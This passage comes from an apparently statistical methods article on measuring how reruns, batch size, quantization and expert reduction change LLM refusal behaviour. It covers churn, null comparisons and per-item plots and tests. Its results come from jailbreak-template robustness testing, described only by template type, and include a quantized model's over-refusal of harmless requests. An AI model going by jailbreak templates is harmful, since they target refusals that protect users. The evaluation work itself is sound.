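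These percentages are higher than the churn between two runs would be, because a request counts as changed if even one of its 20 answers has a different label. An item with a failure probability of 0.01 has a 2% chance of getting different labels in two answers and an 18% chance in twenty. The percentages also depend on the number of labels. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label, but this fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as unsafe, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted it as safe.

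Comparing the five seeds at a single temperature comes closer to what an evaluator would see in a rerun. The share of requests that got more than one label in five answers was:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

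When five answers don't all have the same label, between 4 and 8 of the 10 possible pairs have different labels, so the 23.6% for Llama at a temperature of 1.0 implies a churn of 9% to 19% between two runs. At a temperature of zero, the four models average 7.8%, which implies a churn of 3% to 6%.

Labels were by far the least stable on requests to reproduce copyrighted material and the most stable on requests about self-harm. The models complied with nearly half of the copyright requests, and 2p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so frequent label changes are expected there. An apparent fix on a copyright prompt is therefore weaker evidence than one on a self-harm prompt that the safety method worked.

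Larsen also reports that a single answer has the same label as the majority of answers to the same request 92.5% of the time across all temperatures, ranging from 98.7% at temperature zero to 90.3% at 1.0. These figures cover only Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as the judge. They are also slightly inflated, because the single answer is counted when determining the majority. And an evaluator could match the majority every time and still miss a failure probability of 40%, since a request that gets 8 unsafe answers out of 20 has a safe majority.

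### Rerunning the model at temperature zero

Larsen's labels changed even at temperature zero, where the model does no random sampling. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains the usual cause of such changes. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the total. Fast inference software chooses that order according to how many requests it is processing together. If two candidate tokens have almost the same score, this rounding difference can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer follows from that token. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates this with one prompt in five batch conditions. Four conditions gave identical text, but in a batch of eight the answer diverged at the 58th token.

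Rerunning a model or changing its batch size usually has little effect on scores. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), rerunning four models on 6,596 phrasings of maths questions changed 1.2% to 2.3% of the outcomes, about equally in both directions. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) varied the batch size for three small models and found that 0.51% of safety labels changed. Kadadekar then reviewed 63 candidate changes by hand and judged 17 of them genuine, which lowers the estimate to 0.16%. In most of the others, automated scoring had misread a reworded refusal. In a wider test of 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. Batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, can remove the effect. Of 55 items whose labels had changed before, 22 changed again with the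 standard software and none changed with the batch-invariant version.

The judge also adds noise. When Larsen ran Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero, it gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests. The judge, which ran at temperature 1.0, still gave mixed labels on 9 of them. For Llama, this happened on only 1 of 643 requests.

Reruns are most useful when an evaluator sets them beside the real comparison. Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, did this for models made up of many "expert" subnetworks, of which only a few process each token. Operators can speed up such a model by running fewer experts per token, and the researchers wanted to know whether this weakens refusals. They used 472 harmful requests, each in its plain form and inside two jailbreak templates. Besides testing the faster version, they reran the unchanged model at temperature zero with the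 prompts in a different order. For Qwen3-30B, the results were:

| New failures / fixes | Unchanged model, rerun | Six experts instead of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Template that discourages refusal | 5 / 3 | 4 / 24 |
| Template that dictates the opening | 6 / 6 | 1 / 18 |

The rerun changed at most 2.5% of labels, with no clear shift toward safe or unsafe, so the faster version's 24 fixes and 4 new failures are hard to attribute to noise. The faster version of this model was safer, but the faster version of Qwen1.5-MoE was much less safe. On the template that discourages refusal, it had 101 new failures and 14 fixes, while the rerun had 9 new failures and 11 fixes.

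The researchers reran each of seven models four times, which gave 84 comparisons across the three forms of the prompts. Up to 12.5% of labels changed in a single comparison, but the net change never exceeded 2.75 points. McNemar's test gave p < 0.05 in 4 of the 84 comparisons, close to the roughly 4.2 expected by chance, so its false positive rate was about right for models that had not changed.

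A single rerun can still mislead. For another model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the first rerun gave 3 new failures and 20 fixes, with p = 0.0005. The other three reruns also had lower unsafe rates than the original run, which suggests the original rate was unusually high. With the average of all five runs as the baseline, the estimated harm from halving the number of experts rose from 13.8 to 15.6 points.

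Reruns can also reveal a change that the average misses. On plain requests, the faster version of Qwen1.5-MoE had 14 new failures and 14 fixes, for a net change of zero. But 28 labels had changed, compared with 9 in the rerun. To test whether this difference was due to chance, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues applied McNemar's test to whether each item's label had changed, and got p = 0.00002. Running fewer experts disturbed the model more than reordering the prompts did, but a rerun can't show whether other modifications of similar size would have disturbed it just as much.

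### Is 4-bit quantization more than noise?

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, studied this problem for quantization. People who run chat models on phones and laptops mostly use 4-bit copies, in which each weight is rounded to one of 16 values. Kaya tested three small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, at temperature zero in all the main comparisons. One test gave each model 562 harmful requests under an attack that makes refusal harder. The other used 400 harmful requests worded as jailbreaks and did not constrain how the model began its answer.

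A rerun would have been useless as a null comparison here. When Kaya regenerated 100 answers from each of two unchanged models, every answer was identical to the original, so a rerun would have put the noise at zero and made every changed label look like an effect of quantization. Kaya instead made 8-bit copies, which assign almost the same probabilities to text as the original models do. Under the attack, the judge's labels gave these results:

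| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy: churn | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| 8-bit copy: net change | +0.7 points | −1.2 points | −1.2 points |
| 4-bit copy: churn | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| 4-bit copy: net change | +6.2 points | 0.0 points | −1.6 points |
| Original, two sampled runs: churn | 15.1% | 18.9% | not tested |

The 8-bit copies changed 3% to 10% of the labels (the churn), but none of their unsafe rates changed significantly. Kaya attributes the label changes to answers close to the boundary between complying and refusing, where a tiny disturbance can change an early token. The 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B had almost the same churn, but only Qwen's unsafe rate changed. Kaya therefore bases conclusions on the net change and reports churn only as context.

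We can check the formula for expected churn against the last row of the table, which comes from a separate experiment at a temperature of 0.7. Kaya estimated the average of p(1 − p) from three answers per prompt and got 0.075 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.091 for Llama-3.2-3B. Doubling these gives an expected churn of 15.0% and 18.2%, close to the observed 15.1% and 18.9%.

The same experiment shows why an evaluator should measure the noise in both versions. Sampled answers from the original Qwen2.5-3B and its 4-bit copy had different labels on 18.1% of prompts, 3 points more than between two runs of the original. But the 4-bit copy was noisier, with an average p(1 − p) of 0.103, compared with 0.075 for the original. Adding these gives an expected churn of 17.8% from noise alone, which accounts for nearly all of the observed 18.1%. The estimates are too rough to rule out real changes on a few prompts,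 since the 95% interval for the 3-point difference runs from −0.7 to +6.8.

### Two real shifts in opposite directions

Under the attack, Qwen2.5-3B's unsafe rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2% according to the judge, with 68 items changing from safe to unsafe and 33 changing from unsafe to safe. Kaya also labelled a sample of the answers by hand, without knowing which version had written them, and these labels showed a much larger increase of 19.4 points. Most of the disagreements between Kaya and the judge were over answers cut off at the 128-token limit. The judge usually labelled an answer unsafe only if it actually contained harmful content, while Kaya counted an answer as harmful once it had clearly begun to provide some.

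The human figure of 19.4 points has a wide 95% interval, from 6.0 to 33.4, because most of it comes from a small sample. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs of answers on which the judge's two labels differed, but these contribute only 4.4 points. The other 15 come from scaling up 50 pairs to represent the remaining 461 prompts. Each of the 25 pairs that the judge had called safe both times represented about 16 prompts, so one such pair could move the estimate by 2.8 points. The 4-bit copy was less safe by both sets of labels, but the size of the change remains uncertain.

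Llama-3.2-3B changed in the opposite direction, but only on the jailbreak prompts. The 4-bit copy fulfilled 34.8% of them, down from 45.0%, with 54 fixes and 13 new failures. The 8-bit copy showed no significant change on the same prompts. Kaya first noticed the effect on a separate set of 200 prompts, where the fall was 14.5 points, and then confirmed it on these 400 new ones. The new prompts were also a useful check on Qwen3-4B, which had seemed to become 10 points less safe on the first set, with 24 new failures and 4 fixes. On the new prompts, its failure rate rose by only 3.8 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

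The 4-bit Llama's extra refusals of harmful jailbreak prompts may not mean it is safer, because it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, 15.2% compared with 9.5% for the original. There was almost no change on ordinary harmless requests. The odds of compliance fell by about 35% on the harmful jailbreak prompts and 41% on the harmless lookalikes, so the model seems to have become more likely to refuse requests in that style rather than better at recognising harm. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, since there were only 17 new refusals and 5 that disappeared, and Kaya had not planned the comparison in advance.

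### Would any disturbance of the same size have done this?

A 4-bit copy differs from the original by one pattern of rounding errors. Kaya built control models with equally large errors in other patterns. For three controls, Kaya shuffled the real errors within small groups of weights, and for three more, Kaya replaced them with random noise. For another control, called the mirror, Kaya reversed the sign of every error. If errors of this size made Llama refuse more regardless of their pattern, the controls should have refused more too.

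| Change in unsafe rate, in points | Qwen2.5-3B, under attack | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Six random controls, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Six random controls, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The random controls averaged close to zero, the mirrors moved opposite to the real copies, and larger doses of the real error had larger effects. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error, not just its size. The mirrors and doses are the best evidence for this, although neither mirror's change was significant by itself.

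For Llama, the average of the six random controls is more reassuring than the individual results. Three of the six moved the unsafe rate by 6 points or more, two down and one up, and all three had 95% intervals that excluded zero. These changes would have been significant in a paired test, even though the errors behind them were arbitrary. The six results have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real copy is only 1.8 standard deviations from their average, compared with 2.8 for Qwen. Kaya's confidence intervals understate this uncertainty because they account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of random controls.

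Llama's shift was real, in that anyone who ran that particular 4-bit copy would get a model that refused more. It is less certain whether quantization moves Llama further than an arbitrary change of the same size would. Kaya's advice to compare each copy with its original applies either way. Another popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's without significantly shifting either model's unsafe rate. The Llama with half the rounding error was already 5.8 points less compliant, but its predictions of ordinary text were almost unchanged, so a standard quality check would probably have missed the shift.

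### Choosing a null comparison

A null comparison should include every source of variation the evaluator wants to discount, but not the effect under study. It should also use the same prompts, judge and settings as the real comparison.

A *rerun* is the simplest choice. It measures noise from the hardware and, if the judge labels the new answers from scratch, from the judge too. Its advantage is that the two runs are interchangeable, so fixes and new failures are equally likely. But at temperature zero a rerun can show little or no noise, as Kaya's did. In that case, it shows only that the intervention changed something.

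*New seeds* are better when users will receive sampled answers, because they show how much the labels will vary in use. Each prompt should have its own seed. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues gave all 472 prompts the same seed within each run, at a temperature of 0.7, and the unsafe rate of the unchanged Qwen1.5-MoE was 53.8%, 49.6% and 39.0% in three runs. If the prompts' results had varied independently, the standard deviation between runs would have been at most 2.3 points. Running fewer experts raised the rate by 16.5 to 17.6 points within each seed, so the paired result was consistent across seeds, but an evaluator who compared runs with different seeds could have been badly misled. Using the same seed before and after an intervention does not generally remove noise, because, as Wang points out, fixing the seed works only on the exact same model.

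A *harmless perturbation* suits changes to the weights or the software, especially at temperature zero. For 4-bit quantization, it can be an 8-bit copy. For a safety prompt, it could be an irrelevant prompt of similar length. For a training method, the nearest equivalent is retraining with a different random seed, which Wang lists as a source of noise. If the budget allows, several random changes as large as the intervention, as in Kaya's controls, are a stricter test than one small change.

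A perturbation used as a null comparison may not be harmless. Across the 15 models in Kadadekar's wider test, changing the batch size turned compliance into refusal 159 times and refusal into compliance 81 times. One of Kaya's 8-bit copies of Llama, made with different software, was 2.8 points less compliant than its original, with p = 0.027 before correction for multiple tests. If the perturbation has a real effect, it can make a harmful intervention look ordinary. A rerun alongside the perturbation helps to catch this, and several reruns and perturbations are better than one of each. The extra computation is often modest for small models. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues could generate and judge answers to 1,416 requests in minutes on a single graphics card.

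## How is a per-item scatter plot drawn and read?

Churn and net change each summarize a whole test in one number, while a scatter plot shows each item as a point whose position gives its unsafe rate before and after the intervention. Medical statisticians have used a similar plot since 1987, when L'Abbé, Detsky and O'Rourke recommended it for combining clinical trials. According to *Effect Model Law*, each point in their plot is a trial, with the risk of a bad outcome in the control group on the horizontal axis and the risk in the treated group on the vertical axis. A trial's two groups contain different people, whereas both versions of a model get the same prompt.

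### Drawing the plot

An evaluator draws the plot in four steps:

1. Sample K answers to each item from each version of the model, with the same settings for both.
2. Have the judge label every answer, and calculate the share of unsafe answers for each item and version.
3. Plot one point per item, with the share before the intervention on the horizontal axis and the share after it on the vertical axis.
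4. Draw the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the two shares are equal.

Items below the diagonal got unsafe answers less often after the intervention, and items above it got them more often. An item's vertical distance from the diagonal, counted as negative if the item is below it, is the paired difference, and the average of these differences is the net change. Some researchers plot accuracy instead, which puts the items that improved above the diagonal, as in Cacioli's plots of the Llama and Qwen updates.

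With K = 1, every share is 0 or 1, so every item falls on one of the four corners of the square. The plot is then equivalent to the two-by-two table, with fixes at the bottom right and new failures at the top left. With K = 10, there are 11 × 11 = 121 possible positions, and many items still overlap.

When items overlap, one option is to draw a single circle at each position, whose area should be proportional to the number of items there. StatsDirect's *L'Abbé Plot*, a page on statistical software for medical trials, instead describes circles whose radius is proportional to the number of subjects, which gives a trial with twice as many subjects four times the area. Shading can also show the count. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) compares two AI raters' scores for 1,716 questions on a grid, with darker cells for more questions. A third option is *jitter*, which shifts each point by a small random amount.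 With K = 10, shifts of less than 0.05 in each direction keep every point closer to its true position than to any other, but they can still move an unchanged item off the diagonal.

With many answers per item, an evaluator can also group the shares of correct answers into bins and print the counts. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, did this for a small model before and after reinforcement learning on maths problems. Each version answered each problem 256 times. Of the 78 problems that the original model solved 65 to 128 times, 65 moved up to the top bin, 12 stayed in the same bin and one moved down.

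### Why most points sit in the corners

Models tend to answer a given item well nearly every time or badly nearly every time. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) reports results for one model that answered each of 93 hard operations research problems eight times. The model never solved 50 of them, always solved 11, and sometimes solved the other 32. Safety tests show the same tendency. For most of the harmful requests in Larsen's study, all 20 answers got the same label.

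Wang found that the U-shaped distribution Beta(p, 1 − p), where p is the model's average score, fits this pattern well on tests of correctness. If it also held for safety, a model with an unsafe rate of 20% would have a failure probability below 5% on about half the items and above 95% on about 2% of them. The expected churn between two runs of that model would be p(1 − p), or 16%, half of what it would be if every item had a failure probability of 20%.

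Leaving out the corners of the plot makes the other points easier to see but can mislead readers. Cacioli's plots omit questions on which both versions scored exactly 0 or 10 out of 10, which were 52% of questions in the Llama comparison and 67% in the Qwen one. By Cacioli's criterion, 86% of the remaining Qwen questions changed reliably, but these were only 28% of the full set. An evaluator who omits the corners should at least report how many items they contain.

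### How far chance can move a point

Suppose an item has the same failure probability p in both versions. Each observed share has a variance of p(1 − p)/K, and because the answers are independent, the variances add up:

Var(share after − share before) = 2p(1 − p) / K

About 95% of such items should therefore fall within this distance of the diagonal:

noise band = ±1.96 √(2p(1 − p) / K)

| Answers per version (K) | p = 0.05 | p = 0.20 | p = 0.50 |
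|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.27 | ±0.50 | ±0.62 |
| 10 | ±0.19 | ±0.35 | ±0.44 |
| 64 | ±0.08 | ±0.14 | ±0.17 |
| 256 | ±0.04 | ±0.07 | ±0.09 |

The band is widest in the middle, where answers are least predictable, and shrinks to nothing at 0 and 1. With K = 10, an unchanged item near p = 0.5 can go from three unsafe answers to seven by chance. With K = 1, the band at p = 0.5 is ±1.39, which is larger than the whole plot. Halving the band's width takes four times as many answers.

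The evaluator doesn't know p, so they usually use the midpoint of the two observed shares instead. This turns the band into an ellipse with its ends at the bottom-left and top-right corners. With K = 10, an item with no unsafe answers before the intervention must have at least four afterwards to fall outside it. The ellipse is only a rough guide near the corners. If p is 0.05, about 11% of unchanged items will move by two or more answers out of ten, beyond the ±0.19 in the table, but only about one in a thousand will fall outside the ellipse. Even an accurate 95% band would leave out about 10 of 200 unchanged items, so deciding which individual items changed takes a formal test.

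Cacioli drew a band of constant width instead, at ±0.17 for the Llama comparison with K = 10. The band is narrow because its width reflects the average noise over all 2,000 questions, and Llama 3 answered 1,430 of them right either all ten times or never. It is much too narrow in the middle of the plot, where an unchanged question with p = 0.5 has about a 50% chance of landing outside it. Cacioli acknowledges the simplification, but reports that letting the width vary with difficulty flagged even more questions as reliably changed.

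Medical researchers have run into the same problem with L'Abbé plots. According to *Quantitative Consensus in Systematic Reviews*, these plots can mislead because they ignore sampling error. In *Graphical plots for investigating heterogeneity in meta-analysis*, Song used simulations to show that trials with event rates near 50% are more likely to look like outliers by chance, and proposed standardising the distances before comparing them. In a safety plot, this would mean dividing each item's difference by its standard error.

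The band covers only variation between answers, so retraining the model could move the points much further. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined 18 training runs from two small maths models, with 64 answers per problem after training. On problems the original models rarely solved, sampling noise made up only 5% and 7% of the variance in a single run's gains. Another 28% and 36% came from differences between problems that were consistent across independent runs. The remaining 57% to 67% was specific to each run, although the runs differed in their data and methods as well as their random seeds. A point far outside the band is therefore good evidence about the one trained model, but weaker evidence about the training method.

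### Four interventions on the same ten prompts

Suppose an evaluator has collected so many answers to ten prompts that noise is negligible. The table gives each prompt's failure rate before and after four different interventions:

| Prompt | Before | Even gain | Gain on two prompts | Mixed result | Reshuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
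| 3 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| 6 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 7 | 30% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 8 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 70% | 60% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 50% | 10% | 70% |
| **Average** | **32%** | **22%** | **22%** | **22%** | **32%** |

The even gain puts all the prompts on a line parallel to the diagonal and 10 points below it. When only two prompts improve, they drop far below the diagonal and the other eight stay on it. The mixed result has the same average, but three prompts are well below the diagonal and three are above it. The three above it got worse, and they had rarely failed before. Lubsen and Tijssen suggested in 1989 that a medical treatment with an average benefit could similarly harm low-risk patients. *Effect Model Law* notes that they had not analysed real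 data.

The reshuffle changes every prompt's failure rate but leaves the distribution of rates the same, with four prompts at 10%, two at 20%, and one each at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average therefore stays at 32%, and the median and the number of prompts that fail more than half the time don't change either. Separate histograms for the two versions would be identical, so the evaluator could detect the change only by comparing each prompt's rate before and after.

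### Plotting the differences

A histogram of the paired differences keeps the prompts matched. The even gain gives a single bar at −10 points. The gain on two prompts gives a tall bar at zero and two short bars far to the left. The other two interventions give bars on both sides of zero.

Real histograms are wider because of noise. In case C, the failure probability fell from 0.20 to 0.15 on each of 200 prompts. With ten answers per version, about 50% of the prompts would look better, 27% worse and 23% the same. Plotting the histogram from a null comparison on the same axes shows how much spread to expect from noise.

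The same differences can be drawn as bars sorted by size, which cancer researchers call a *waterfall plot*. *Assessment of Accuracy of Waterfall Plot Representations of Response Rates* describes the standard version, with one bar per patient for the best percentage change in tumour size. Sorting makes the prompts with the largest changes easy to find, but it also produces a smooth slope from improvement to harm even when the differences are only noise. To address this, *STatistically Assigned Response Criteria in Solid Tumors (STARCIST)* marks the limits of spurious change on a waterfall plot of scan results from 60 lung-cancer patients. A second version sorts the patients by the statistical significance of their change instead of its size. This would suit safety data too, since a change of three answers in ten is stronger evidence of a real change on a prompt that rarely fails than on one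 that fails half the time.

Researchers sometimes report only how many items accuracy rose on and how many it fell on. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that a modified model was more accurate than its original on 26 competition problems and less accurate on 4, and presents this as evidence that the gain was spread over many problems. The counts are strong evidence of the direction of the change but weaker evidence that it was spread out, because a problem with one more correct answer out of sixteen counts as much as a problem with ten more.

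### Difference against mean

An evaluator may also want to know whether the intervention helped more on prompts that used to fail often. A plot with the difference on the vertical axis and the failure rate before the intervention on the horizontal axis will show a trend even when there is no real one. An item that by chance got unusually many unsafe answers in the first round will probably get fewer in the second, so it will seem to have improved.

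Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, worked out the size of this effect. If two sets of measurements have the same spread and a correlation of ρ, the expected correlation between the difference (second minus first) and the first measurement is

−√((1 − ρ) / 2)

They illustrated the problem with 200 pairs of blood-pressure readings, one from the arm and one from a finger. The difference, finger minus arm, had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading and +0.44 with the finger reading, so the apparent trend reversed depending on which reading they plotted it against. Two runs of an unchanged model would have the same problem. If its failure probabilities followed Wang's U-shaped distribution, the false correlation would be −0.21 with ten answers per item and −0.5 with one.

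Cacioli found that hard questions mostly improved and easy ones mostly got worse. Of the plotted questions that Llama 3 got right at most twice in ten attempts, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. Of those it got right at least eight times, 105 got worse and none improved. But part of this pattern comes from the rule for omitting questions, because a question that Llama 3 always got wrong could stay on the plot only if Llama 3.1 got it right at least once. Cacioli attributes some of the pattern to regression toward the middle, but points out that this would not explain why Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law.

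Kim and colleagues' conclusion that training sacrifices the hardest problems has a similar weakness. Of the problems that the original model solved one to four times in 256 attempts, 16.7% were never solved after training. But an unchanged model would also fail to solve some of them on a second run. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of no successes in 256 attempts, and one with a rate of 4 in 256 has a 2% chance. If the four counts were equally common, about 14% of these problems would go unsolved by chance alone.

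To fix this, Bland and Altman plot the difference against the average of the two measurements, as they had proposed in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (1986). This in effect rotates the scatter plot by 45 degrees, so the diagonal becomes a horizontal line at zero and small differences are easier to see. It mostly removes the false trend, which can still appear if one version's answers are much noisier than the other's.

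Their plot also includes lines at the average difference and at the *limits of agreement*, which are 1.96 standard deviations above and below the average and should contain about 95% of the differences. In the 1986 paper, two devices for measuring how fast people can breathe out gave readings with a correlation of 0.94, but the limits ran from −80 to +76 litres per minute, too wide for doctors to use the devices interchangeably. Similarly, a high correlation between failure rates before and after a safety method doesn't show that the model hasn't changed. In the even gain above, the correlation is 1 although the model improved on every prompt.

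The limits assume that the differences follow a bell curve, but differences in failure rates often don't. In the example where the gain comes from two prompts, the limits run from about −52 to +32 points, even though no prompt got worse. Bland and Altman advise checking a histogram of the differences for this reason.

Using separate answers for the two axes also avoids the false trend. For one of the original models, Duan split the 256 answers to each problem into 128 for choosing which problems to study and two sets of 64 as separate baselines for comparing training runs. When runs share a baseline, an unlucky set of original answers makes them all seem to improve on the same problem. Separate baselines lowered Duan's measure of agreement between runs from 0.89 to 0.80 for one original model and from 0.90 to 0.84 for the other, so most of the agreement was real.

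### How much of the gain comes from a few prompts?

A *concentration curve* shows whether a method helps broadly or on only a few prompts. The evaluator ranks the items from largest to smallest improvement, then plots the cumulative share of the total improvement against the share of items included. The even gain produces a straight line. For the gain on two prompts, the curve reaches 60% at the first prompt and 100% at the second.

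Dividing by the net change gives the wrong shares for the mixed result. The differences over the ten prompts add up to −100 points, but the three largest improvements are 80, 60 and 40 points, so the curve climbs to 80%, 140% and then 180% before the losses bring it back down to 100%. For the reshuffle, the net change is zero, so the shares are undefined.

The solution is to draw separate curves for improvements and losses, each as a share of its own total. In the mixed result, improvements total 180 points and losses total 80, and the prompt that improved most accounts for 44% of the improvements. Dividing by a small or uncertain gain is a problem in other settings too. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* estimates that the modified model recovered 92% of the gain from full training on one set of problems, with a 95% interval from 76% to 121%, and explains that the interval is wide partly because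 the gain in the denominator is uncertain.

Noise makes improvements look more concentrated than they are, even with separate curves. In case C with ten answers per version, every prompt truly improves by 5 points, but averaged over all prompts, the observed improvements are 9.3 points and the observed losses 4.3. The top fifth of prompts seem to supply about 60% of the improvement but actually supply 20%, because ranking puts the prompts with the luckiest results at the top, where their luck adds to their measured improvement.

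To correct for this, the evaluator can rank the prompts using half of the answers from each version and measure the improvement with the other half. The luck in one half doesn't carry over to the other, so in case C the top fifth would on average account for 20% of the net improvement. The ranking would be noisier, though, because each half contains only five answers per version.

### Comparing many versions at once

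A scatter plot can compare only two versions. To compare more, evaluators use a *heatmap*, which has a row for each item, a column for each model or version, and colours for the scores. The data for safety heatmaps already exist. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), for example, uses results from 82 models on the 5,694 items of AIR-Bench 2024, a test of harmful requests. Wang's heatmaps of maths and programming tests sort the questions from easiest to hardest and place each model by its overall accuracy. Models with similar overall scores tend to succeed on the same questions.

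For a before-and-after study, colour can represent the paired difference, with a neutral shade for zero. Rows should be ordered by other data, such as the average failure rate across models outside the study, because sorting by the failure rates used to calculate the differences would bring back the false trend.

A row with the same colour across many columns may reflect something about the item itself. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) compares four models' answers to 433 questions in two languages. Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the languages, but many individual results changed. The researchers looked for questions where at least three of the four models changed in the same direction, which could mean that the translation had altered the question. They took the outcome as indirect evidence that the translation had not systematically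 altered the questions.

Noise can produce odd rows too. Wang's data page for SWE-bench Verified lists 24% of the programming tasks as negatively correlated with overall model quality across 150 models, meaning that better models tended to do worse on them. Each model had only one answer per task, and Wang cautions that nobody can reliably identify individual questions as faulty from answers this noisy.

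Agreement between columns also depends on which models they represent. Duan found that training runs from the same original model largely improved on the same problems, but the average gains for the two original models had a correlation of only 0.25. For Cacioli's Llama and Qwen updates, the correlation between changes on the same questions was even lower, at 0.11.

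## Which items changed, and which only seem to have changed?

An evaluator is in a better position to learn what an intervention did to one prompt than most medical researchers are to learn what a treatment did to one patient. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* explains that a trial that treats each participant once can estimate the average effect on a group, but not the effect on any one person, because nobody sees how that person would have done without the treatment. Counting the patients who "responded" doesn't solve this problem. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, a paper on Alzheimer's disease, points out that a drug with a trivial effect can raise the share of responders by pushing borderline patients over the threshold.

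To measure a treatment's effect on one patient, researchers have to switch that patient between treatments several times, which is called an *n-of-1 trial*. Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, describe one in which seven people with ulcerative colitis each spent two two-week periods on nicotine gum and two on a placebo. Such trials generally work only if the illness is long-lasting and the treatment's effects are reversible. *Response heterogeneity* adds that they are rare because they tend to be long, expensive or unethical, and that the effects of some treatments, such as psychotherapy, may not wear off between periods.

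A language model with saved weights has none of these problems. The old version still exists after the intervention, and earlier answers don't affect later ones if each prompt starts a new conversation. An evaluator can so collect as many independent answers from each version as the budget allows, in any order. The result applies only to those two versions, since retraining might have changed the answers to different prompts. A company may also withdraw the old version of a hosted model before anyone tests it again.

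### Testing one prompt

Suppose a prompt gets no unsafe answers out of ten before the intervention and five out of ten after it. *Fisher's exact test* pools the 20 answers, of which 5 are unsafe. If the intervention made no difference, any 5 of the 20 were equally likely to be the unsafe ones. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 answers from 20, and in 252 of them all 5 come from after the intervention. The probability of this result is therefore 1.6%, or 3.3% after doubling it to include an equally extreme result in the other direction.

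With ten answers per version, a prompt that got worse needs at least this many unsafe answers afterwards to reach p < 0.05:

| Unsafe answers before | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers needed after | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The test is cautious because the counts are whole numbers and the p-value can't equal exactly 5%. It would flag an unchanged prompt with a failure probability of 0.5 only 1.3% of the time. But it also misses many real changes. If the failure probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, which most developers would want to know about, the test detects the change only about 30% of the time with ten answers per version. Detecting it 80% of the time takes around 25 answers per version. With three answers per version, the test can never reach significance, since even a change from none unsafe to all unsafe gives p = 0.10.

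### Testing every prompt

A safety test may contain hundreds of prompts, and at the 5% level an evaluator could flag up to 9 of 180 unchanged ones. If only 20 prompts really changed, those 9 false positives would make up a large part of the flagged list. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the flagged items. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of N with a limit of 0.05 × k/N. The evaluator then flags the item with the largest p-value within its limit, and every item ranked before it.

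Here are ten prompts with ten answers per version:

| Prompt | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.0007 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 2 | 7 | 0.070 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.045 |
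| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.050 |

Benjamini–Hochberg flags prompts 1 to 5. Without correction, the evaluator would also flag prompt 6. Holm's method flags only prompts 1 to 3, and Bonferroni only 1 and 2. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the sensible choice for a list of prompts that someone will read anyway, since one false alarm in twenty takes only a few minutes to check.

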